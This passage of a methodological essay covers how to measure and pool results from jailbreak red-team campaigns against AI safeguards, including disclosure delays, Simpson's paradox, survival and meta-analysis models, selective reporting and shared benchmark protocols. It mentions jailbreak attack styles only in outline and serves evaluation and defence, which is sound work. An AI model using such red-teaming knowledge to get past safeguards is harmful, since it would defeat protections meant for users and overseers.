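Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would collect jailbreak reports, grade them by a common standard, and publish their frequency, severity and time to fix for each model. Software researchers already publish delays in a form that reveals nothing about how an attack works. *Aftershock* (2026) measured how long fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, took to reach Android:

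| Target | Cases | Median delay | Unpatched after 30 days | After 90 days | After 180 days | After one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly versions of the Android kernel | 201 | 21.5 days | 39.3% | 8.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Google Pixel phones | 8 | 181 days | 100% | 87.5% | 50% | 0% |

This study measures time from when a fix is published for Linux. For jailbreaks, measurement should start when the developer receives the report, so that it includes the time spent working out a fix. The table would need to include reports that are still open, because leaving them out would make patching look faster. It should also give the number of reports that the developer rejected or judged minor. Developers grade severity themselves, so they could otherwise improve their figures by reclassifying the slowest cases.

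Google argues that disclosure programmes aren't the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree and point out that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. If fixes do arrive gradually, a single patch date would be misleading. Developers could instead publish the share of retests in which a jailbreak still works 30, 90 and 180 days after it was reported, averaged over many jailbreaks.

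Developers could also keep every reported jailbreak in a private collection and rerun each one several times whenever they update a model or its safeguards. They could then publish how many had stopped working and how many had started working again, as a measure of persistence across versions. Grouping the results by quarter, and delaying them when there are few cases, would make it harder for attackers to tell which jailbreaks still work.

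## Pooling results from several red-team campaigns

Most red-team campaigns produce too few breaks to compare two defences, so analysts will want to combine several campaigns. Simply adding up the counts can reverse the result. Suppose one campaign with novices and another with experts both test defences X and Y, with the same time limit for every session.

| | Sessions in which X broke | Sessions in which Y broke |
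|---|---|---|
| Novice campaign | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Expert campaign | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Both added together | 41 of 100 (41%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Defence X did better than Y in each campaign but looks twice as bad in the pooled results, because experts ran 80% of the sessions against X and only 20% of those against Y. This is Simpson's paradox. The pooled gap of 21 percentage points is highly significant (p ≈ 0.001), and more sessions with the same imbalance would make analysts more confident in the wrong conclusion.

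The remedy is to stratify by comparing X with Y within each campaign and then combining the comparisons. If the defences were equally good, X would be expected to have 80% of the 52 breaks in the expert campaign and 20% of the nine in the novice campaign, or 43.4 in all. It had 41. The risk of a break was 5 points lower for X with novices and 10 points lower with experts. The usual weight for each campaign is $n_Xn_Y/(n_X+n_Y)$, which is 16 for both, so the combined difference is 7.5 points in favour of X. Its 95% interval runs from 21 points in favour of X to 6 in favour of Y, so these campaigns don't show that either defence is better.

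Stratifying works here only because both campaigns tested both defences. If experts had attacked only X and novices only Y, no analysis could separate the quality of the defence from the skill of the attackers.

### What has to match

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, success rates can be compared only if they estimate the same thing and measure it validly. The same condition applies to pooling. To pool times to a break, six things have to match across campaigns, though analysts can repair some mismatches afterwards if the red teams kept good records.

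| What should match | Possible repair |
|---|---|
| Event | Score all the saved answers again under one definition |
| Attacker's skill and resources | Compare defences only within campaigns |
| Access, such as feedback from the classifier or the risk of a ban | Compare defences only within campaigns |
| Clock | Use a clock that every campaign recorded |
| Horizon | Cut every campaign off at the length of the shortest |
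| Defence version | Treat each version as a separate defence |

Differences in attack budget can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the open-weight model Vicuna, one that rewrites the request and one that hides it in a story. Rewriting led by 32 percentage points under the original settings. When they limited both attacks to five responses, which also meant cutting the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, rewriting trailed by 50 points. Studies can also differ in what they count as a jailbreak, which is why *Helpful to a Fault* doesn't report its attack success rates beside those of the rival method X-Teaming.

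Differences in attacker skill between campaigns distort the pooled results less than differences in the event being measured, because skill affects both defences within a campaign. But the benefit of a defence may also depend on skill. A filter that stops novices may do nothing against experts, in which case the average effect would be inaccurate for both groups.

### Pooling session-level data

Pooling works best with a record of every session in every campaign. *Individual participant data meta‐analysis of intervention studies with time‐to‐event outcomes* (de Jong, Moons and colleagues, 2020), a review of methods for medical trials, lists the advantages of having such records for each participant, which include standard definitions of events and follow-up and being able to examine hazard ratios that change with time. It recommends a Cox model stratified by trial as the usual starting point.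 *Helpful to a Fault* uses the same model stratified by harmful intent, and here the strata are campaigns. Each campaign has its own baseline hazard, and all of them share one hazard ratio of X to Y. The model therefore compares a break by an expert only with the other expert sessions still running.

A campaign in which nobody breaks either defence adds nothing to this estimate, because the partial likelihood has one term per break. Such a campaign may still be good evidence that both defences are strong, so analysts should report the survival curves as well as the hazard ratio.

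Stratifying is inefficient when there are many small campaigns. A shared frailty model assumes instead that the baseline hazards have the same shape and differ only in size:

$$h_j(t\mid x)=\eta_j\,h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

Here *x* is 1 for X and 0 for Y, $e^{\beta}$ is the hazard ratio, and the frailty $\eta_j$ is a random multiplier for the whole of campaign *j*. Analysts usually assume that it follows a gamma distribution or that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. In the second case, with a standard deviation of σ for the logarithm, the median hazard ratio describes how much campaigns differ:

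$$\mathrm{MHR}=\exp\bigl(\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(0.75)$ is about 0.674. If σ is 1 and we pick two campaigns at random, the hazard in the more dangerous one will be at least 2.6 times the hazard in the other half of the time.

It is doubtful that the hazard has the same shape in every red-team campaign. Attackers who receive detailed feedback may learn quickly, so the hazard rises in their campaign but not in others. A frailty model also uses some information from differences between campaigns, so it can bring back part of the bias in the X and Y example, where X faced mostly experts. De Jong and colleagues mention centring the treatment variable within each trial, which removes those differences from the comparison. For a handful of campaigns with dozens of breaks each, stratifying by campaign is safer.

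Both models above assume that X has the same effect in every campaign. Replacing $\beta$ with $\beta+b_j$, where $b_j$ is a random deviation for each campaign, relaxes this assumption. De Jong and colleagues recommend using such random effects and also looking for the causes of the variation. In their example, which pooled five trials of two epilepsy drugs with 1,225 patients, the log hazard ratio had a standard deviation of only 0.099 between trials. Campaigns with different attackers and rules could easily vary more than that.

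### Pooling summary estimates

If developers won't share their session records, each can still estimate a log hazard ratio $\hat\beta_j$ and its variance $V_j$, and analysts can pool these in a second stage. The random-effects model for this stage is

$$\hat\beta_j\sim N(\beta_j,\,V_j),\qquad \beta_j\sim N(\beta,\,\tau^2)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the true effect in campaign *j*, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true effects between campaigns. The pooled estimate is a weighted average:

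$$\hat\beta=\frac{\sum_j w_j\hat\beta_j}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\frac{1}{V_j+\hat\tau^2},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta)\approx\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Setting $\tau^2$ to zero gives the common-effect model, in which campaigns differ only by chance. The traditional estimate of $\tau^2$, by DerSimonian and Laird, starts with common-effect weights $a_j=1/V_j$ and the average $\bar\beta$ that they produce:

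$$Q=\sum_j a_j(\hat\beta_j-\bar\beta)^2,\qquad \hat\tau^2=\max\left(0,\ \frac{Q-(J-1)}{\sum_j a_j-\sum_j a_j^2/\sum_j a_j}\right)$$

If all *J* campaigns had the same true effect, *Q* would average about *J* − 1, so $\hat\tau^2$ depends on how far *Q* exceeds *J* − 1.

Four invented campaigns comparing a new defence with an old one give hazard ratios of 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 and 1.20, with standard errors of 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.35 on the log scale. *Q* is 7.3 and $\hat\tau$ is 0.38. The pooled hazard ratio is close to 0.59 with or without random effects, but its uncertainty depends heavily on the method.

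| Method | Estimated hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common effect | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Random effects, normal interval | 0.58 | 0.36 to 0.95 |
| Random effects, Hartung–Knapp interval | 0.58 | 0.25 to 1.37 |
| Prediction interval for a new campaign | 0.58 | 0.08 to 4.1 |

The normal interval treats $\hat\tau^2$ as the true value. Partlett and Riley (2016) note in *Random effects meta‐analysis* that this may be inappropriate, especially with few studies. The Hartung–Knapp method estimates the variance from the scatter of the results and uses a *t*-distribution with *J* − 1 degrees of freedom. According to de Jong and colleagues, its intervals did well in simulations with as few as two studies, unless there were very few events.

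Red-team campaigns usually record very few events. If one defence never breaks in a campaign, the estimated log hazard ratio is infinite and can't go into the weighted average. De Jong and colleagues suggest either using Firth's correction, which keeps such estimates finite, or fitting a single model to all the session-level data. Dropping the campaign would be a serious mistake, since it could contain the best evidence for the defence.

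### Predicting the next campaign

A developer usually wants to know how a defence will do against the next group of attackers, not just the average effect in past campaigns. A prediction interval is meant to contain the true effect in a new, similar campaign. The usual formula is

$$\hat\beta\pm t_{J-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta)}$$

where $t_{J-2}$ is the 97.5th percentile of a *t*-distribution with *J* − 2 degrees of freedom. For four campaigns this multiplier is 4.3, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. In the example, a new campaign could plausibly find that the new defence cuts the hazard by 92% or quadruples it.

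Much of that width comes from uncertainty about $\tau$. A standard 95% interval for $\tau$ in the example runs from 0, where all campaigns would have the same true hazard ratio, to about 2.1, where a campaign's true hazard ratio could easily be eight times higher or lower than the average. De Jong and colleagues conclude that no available method can reliably estimate heterogeneity from fewer than ten trials, or when trials are small or events are rare. An estimate of zero from three campaigns is therefore very weak evidence that their effects are the same.

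Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated 3,024 scenarios in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* and found a further weakness in prediction intervals. A 95% interval should contain 95% of true effects on average over many meta-analyses, but any single interval can contain far more or far fewer, and readers can't tell which from the published interval. In one scenario with five studies and high heterogeneity, the method with the best average performance produced intervals containing more than 99% of the true effects in 60% of cases. A few intervals that contained only 20% to 60% brought the average down to 95%.

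Hierarchical Bayesian models use the same two-level structure but add prior distributions for $\beta$ and $\tau$. They also give a revised estimate for each campaign, which for known $\beta$ and $\tau$ is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j}\,\hat\beta_j+\frac{V_j}{\tau^2+V_j}\,\beta$$

This formula pulls imprecise results towards the average, an effect called shrinkage. For the four campaigns, it changes the hazard ratio of 1.20 to 0.86 and that of 0.30 to 0.43. A full Bayesian analysis would also average over the plausible values of $\tau$.

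With four campaigns, the prior for $\tau$ can determine the conclusion. If $\tau$ were 0.2, the 95% prediction interval would be 0.34 to 1.0, and a new campaign would almost certainly favour the new defence. If $\tau$ were 1, the interval would be 0.06 to 5.3. The data are compatible with both values. Analysts should therefore choose the prior before they see the results, justify it from similar campaigns, and show how the interval changes under other reasonable priors.

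AI researchers already use random-effects models for other purposes. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests whether an evaluation can end early without changing its conclusions. It compares each full run of 2,000 trials with a shortened version of the same run, then pools the differences in a Bayesian random-effects model. The model uses shrinkage to settle comparisons that are undecided on their own. This is easier than pooling red-team campaigns because one team controlled every run.

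### Campaigns of different lengths

Analysts shouldn't average hazard ratios from campaigns of different lengths when the ratio changes with time. For the earlier defences A and B, whose survival curves cross at 24 hours, the Cox hazard ratio of A relative to B is 0.40 in a 20-hour campaign and 1.10 in a 40-hour one. With 100 sessions per defence in each campaign, the common-effect average is about 0.8, which would suggest a modest advantage for A even though A has a large advantage up to hour 20 and a large disadvantage afterwards.

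Although the hazards were identical in the two campaigns and only the stopping time differed, the random-effects model would also give a $\hat\tau$ of about 0.7, wrongly suggesting that the defences had performed very differently. De Jong and colleagues list changing hazard ratios combined with unequal follow-up as a source of heterogeneity between trials, and they prefer to model the change in the hazard ratio directly.

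If analysts have session-level data, they can estimate one hazard ratio for the first 20 hours using both campaigns, and another for hours 20 to 40 using only the longer campaign. To model a ratio that changes more smoothly, they can fit the same flexible curve to the log hazard ratio in every campaign and pool the curve's coefficients jointly.

Pooling also makes it easier to detect a hazard ratio that changes over time. Guyot, Ades and colleagues (2012), in *Enhanced secondary analysis of survival data*, point out that testing for proportional hazards on the combined individual data is always better than testing single trials. The pooled data from four campaigns may fail the test even if each campaign passes it separately.

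### Pooling RMST differences

RMST avoids the assumption of proportional hazards, provided that every campaign uses the same horizon *L*. For each campaign, analysts calculate

$$\hat D_j(L)=\int_0^L\bigl[\hat S_{jX}(t)-\hat S_{jY}(t)\bigr]\,dt$$

and its variance, then pool the differences with the random-effects weights above. Lueza, Rotolo and colleagues (2016), in *Bias and precision of methods for estimating the difference*, compared four ways of combining RMST in simulated trials and recommend this one, using Kaplan-Meier curves for each trial. Merging all the data into one large trial was unbiased in their simulations, but it understated the uncertainty when the treatment effect varied between trials. The lack of bias probably depends on having treatment groups of similar size within each trial, which is exactly what the X and Y campaigns lack.

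Some campaigns may stop before the chosen horizon. Lueza and colleagues extend the curve by assuming that the average hazard up to the last observed event, at time $t_{\max}$, continues:

$$\hat S(t)=\exp\left\{\frac{t}{t_{\max}}\ln\hat S(t_{\max})\right\},\qquad t>t_{\max}$$

This would greatly overestimate how long defence A holds up. Its hazard is low for the first 20 hours, so the extended curve shows 45% of sessions unbroken at 40 hours, when the true figure is 1%. The estimated RMST up to 40 hours would be 27.5 hours instead of 19.8, and A's lead over B would be about 10 hours instead of 2.5. When attackers learn, the horizon should be no later than the end of the shortest campaign. Analysts who need a longer horizon should leave out the shorter campaigns and say so.

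RMST differences also depend on how strong the attackers are. Suppose a defence halves a constant hazard for experts and novices alike (a hazard ratio of 0.5), and the horizon is 40 hours. If experts break the undefended model at 0.05 per hour, the defence adds 8.0 hours of average unbroken time. If novices break it at 0.005 per hour, the defence adds only 1.8 hours, because most of their sessions would have stayed unbroken anyway. An average of 4.9 hours would be misleading for either group, so analysts should publish the separate differences beside any pooled value.

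Campaigns in which neither defence breaks also cause a problem for restricted mean survival time. Both survival curves stay at 1, so the estimated difference and its estimated variance are both zero. A common-effect analysis would give such a campaign infinite weight. Analysts have to replace the zero variance with a realistic one, for example with a Bayesian model of the survival curves.

### Rebuilding data from published curves

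Many studies publish a Kaplan-Meier curve but no data. Guyot and colleagues developed an algorithm that works backwards from the picture. A researcher clicks along the curve with digitising software to record its coordinates. The algorithm then inverts the Kaplan-Meier formula to find the number of events at each step:

$$d_i=n_i\left(1-\frac{\hat S(t_i)}{\hat S(t_{i-1})}\right)$$

The number at risk, $n_i$, is hard to recover from the curve alone. A fall from 0.70 to 0.60 could mean that one of seven sessions broke or that ten of 70 did. Many medical papers print the numbers at risk below the curve at several times, and the algorithm adjusts its estimate of the censoring between those times until its numbers at risk match the printed ones.

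Three people each tested the algorithm twice on six pairs of curves. Rebuilt survival probabilities were typically within 0.3 percentage points of the published values. Rebuilt hazard ratios were typically within 2% when the paper gave both the numbers at risk and the total number of events. With neither, the typical error was about 20%, and the upper confidence limit on the error was nearly a factor of five. Kim, Chalise and He (2025) rebuilt data from 46 curves in *Reconstructing patient level survival data from published Kaplan-Meier curves*, and most hazard ratios differed from the originals by less than 5%. *IPDfromKM* (Liu, Zhou and Lee, 2021) provides free software for the whole process.

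Rebuilding the data from a published curve is easier for many jailbreak experiments than for medical trials. In *Helpful to a Fault*, for example, every attack ran until it succeeded or reached the ten-strategy limit, so multiplying the height of the discovery curve at any point by the 176 prompts gives the number of successful attacks up to that point.

A rebuilt dataset contains times but not the circumstances of each session. The combined curves for X and Y don't show which sessions involved experts, so the reversal would remain. It would also be impossible to match prompts between models or identify an attacker who took part twice. Reconstruction is therefore most useful when the original study published a separate curve for each type of attacker.

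*Impact of red blood cell transfusion on clinical outcomes after cardiovascular surgery* rebuilt patient data from published survival curves and fitted a Cox model with a frailty for each study. Where hazards weren't proportional, it pooled differences in restricted mean survival time instead. A red-team analysis could follow the same steps.

### Campaigns that aren't independent

Random-effects formulas assume that the campaigns are independent. If *J* estimates have the same variance *V* and a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of their average is

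$$\frac{V}{J}\bigl[1+(J-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If the results of four campaigns have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is only as precise as the average of 1.6 independent campaigns. Adding more campaigns with the same correlation cannot raise that number above two.

Shared requests are one source of correlation between campaigns. When Hughes and colleagues repeated their attack on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds, the log of the number of attempts needed to break each request had correlations of 0.78 and 0.86 between runs. Campaigns that use the same requests therefore give much of the same information about which requests are vulnerable. Together they can estimate the risk for those requests precisely but leave much uncertainty about others.

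Later attackers can also use jailbreaks found in earlier campaigns. If attackers in the first campaign publish a jailbreak for Y, attackers in the second can break Y in minutes, while those assigned to X have to start from nothing. Y would look much weaker in the second campaign, but this would not independently confirm the first result. Analysts can report one estimate for attackers who know all the published methods and another that counts each method only once.

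The pool of skilled red-teamers is small, so the same experts may appear in several campaigns. If each person kept the same anonymous code across campaigns, analysts could add a frailty term for the attacker as well as the campaign. De Jong and colleagues also describe marginal models, which adjust the standard errors for the correlation instead of modelling it. Those adjustments work poorly with few independent clusters. Under either method, if three experts produced nearly all the breaks, the results would mainly reflect those three people.

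Selective publication can distort the pooled result more than any of these. Suppose a defence has no effect, each campaign has about 16 breaks, and developers publish only the campaigns that show a statistically significant benefit. The published hazard ratios would average about 0.31. They would also vary less than expected from chance alone, because selection keeps only one end of the distribution. The estimate of $\tau^2$ would be zero, and a common-effect model would give a narrow interval far from the true hazard ratio of 1.

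Selective reporting can also make attacks look more successful than they are, since researchers have little reason to write up an attack that failed. The two biases wouldn't reliably cancel out, because they affect different defences and kinds of study. If teams listed each campaign in a public register before it started, readers could at least see how many results are missing.

### The average campaign or the worst one

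An average over campaigns can hide the result that matters most to a developer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives two figures for an automated attack: the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Attempts rarely succeeded in any domain. However, at least one attempt succeeded in most scenarios in domains such as cyber misuse and influence operations, compared with fewer than half of the scenarios in biology and chemistry.

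*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes two measures of this gap for variants of an attack. The variant sensitivity measure is

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best ASR}-\text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

and union coverage is the share of prompts that at least one variant breaks. If one variant has an ASR of 60% and nine others have 5%, the mean is 10.5% and the VSM is 0.83. Union coverage could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, depending on whether the weaker variants break different prompts.

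The same measures could describe campaigns, but the worst observed break rate tends to overstate the worst true one. Suppose ten campaigns each run 20 sessions, and every session has a 20% chance of a break. The campaign with the most breaks will have a break rate of about 34% on average, even though the true rate is 20% for all ten. The worst result also tends to get worse as the number of campaigns grows, so developers who test more would look less safe. Shrinking each campaign's estimated break rate towards the average across campaigns reduces this bias.

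The average effect, weighted to match the expected mix of attackers, is the right quantity for choosing between two defences when that mix is known. The strongest plausible attackers matter more when deciding whether a dangerous model is safe to release, because one person can find a universal jailbreak and share it with everyone else. Treating the campaign with the most breaks as the strongest after seeing the results introduces bias. Evaluators can avoid much of this bias by naming the strongest campaign in advance, based on its attackers' experience, access and hours.

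### Common test protocols

Pooling would be much easier if campaigns followed the same rules. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes one attempt at a shared procedure. It tests eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories. Every model receives each prompt both on its own and inside known jailbreaks, and the same judges score all the answers. The resilience gap is how much the share of safe answers falls when the jailbreaks are added.

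The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without the attack to 18.65% under it, an average gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three models with at most 31 billion parameters had a mean gap of about 21 points. If the overall figure weights all eight models equally, the five larger ones must have had a mean gap slightly below zero, so the overall average describes neither group well. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest possible reasons including real robustness, failure to understand the altered prompts, and errors by the judges.

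Measuring each model against its own baseline makes results easier to compare, and keeping the exact attacks secret makes it harder for developers to train for the test. But the benchmark uses single messages and known attacks, so it doesn't include adaptive attackers or measure how long they take to break a model. A version that allowed a fixed number of repeated attempts would give a survival curve for each model.

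SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped develop the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard for evaluators, says it tests versions of a model as close as possible to those the public will use, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to find out what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards. Testers could use such a version as the undefended control in a campaign.

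GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations. Developers would report results on shared benchmarks for each category of biological risk, and how often their safeguards block harmless prompts. They would describe in a standard way how easily attackers can get past the safeguards and how the model performs once they do. They would report separately on each major deployment, since one model may have different safeguards on different platforms. They would also explain how they reassess safeguards after new findings. As a model's ability to help with biological weapons grows, the required safeguards would become stricter. Vetted scientists could get access with fewer restrictions, in exchange for closer oversight.

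These proposals would fix several of the mismatches in the table above, particularly those in the event and the defence version. To support pooling, a standard report on how easily safeguards fail would also need to measure time in the same way across campaigns and include the hours of attackers who found nothing. GovAI outlines composite "safeguard levels" that would combine evidence about the model, access controls and monitoring after release. These would help evaluators judge whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. Such levels could help regulators, but analysts can't recover a survival curve from them, so developers would still need to publish the underlying results.

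A protocol could also require every campaign to include the same reference defence. Analysts could then use network meta-analysis, a method from medical statistics, to compare defences that no campaign had tested together. If defence X has a hazard ratio of 0.5 against the reference in one campaign and defence Y has 0.8 in another, the indirect ratio of X to Y is 0.5/0.8, or 0.63. The variances of the log ratios add, so if both have a standard error of 0.3, the 95% interval runs from 0.27 to 1.44. This comparison assumes that each defence would have done equally well, relative to the reference, in the other campaign. The reference defence also has to stay secret or be so widely known that every attacker starts with the same knowledge of it. Otherwise it will get weaker from one campaign to the next and make newer defences look stronger.
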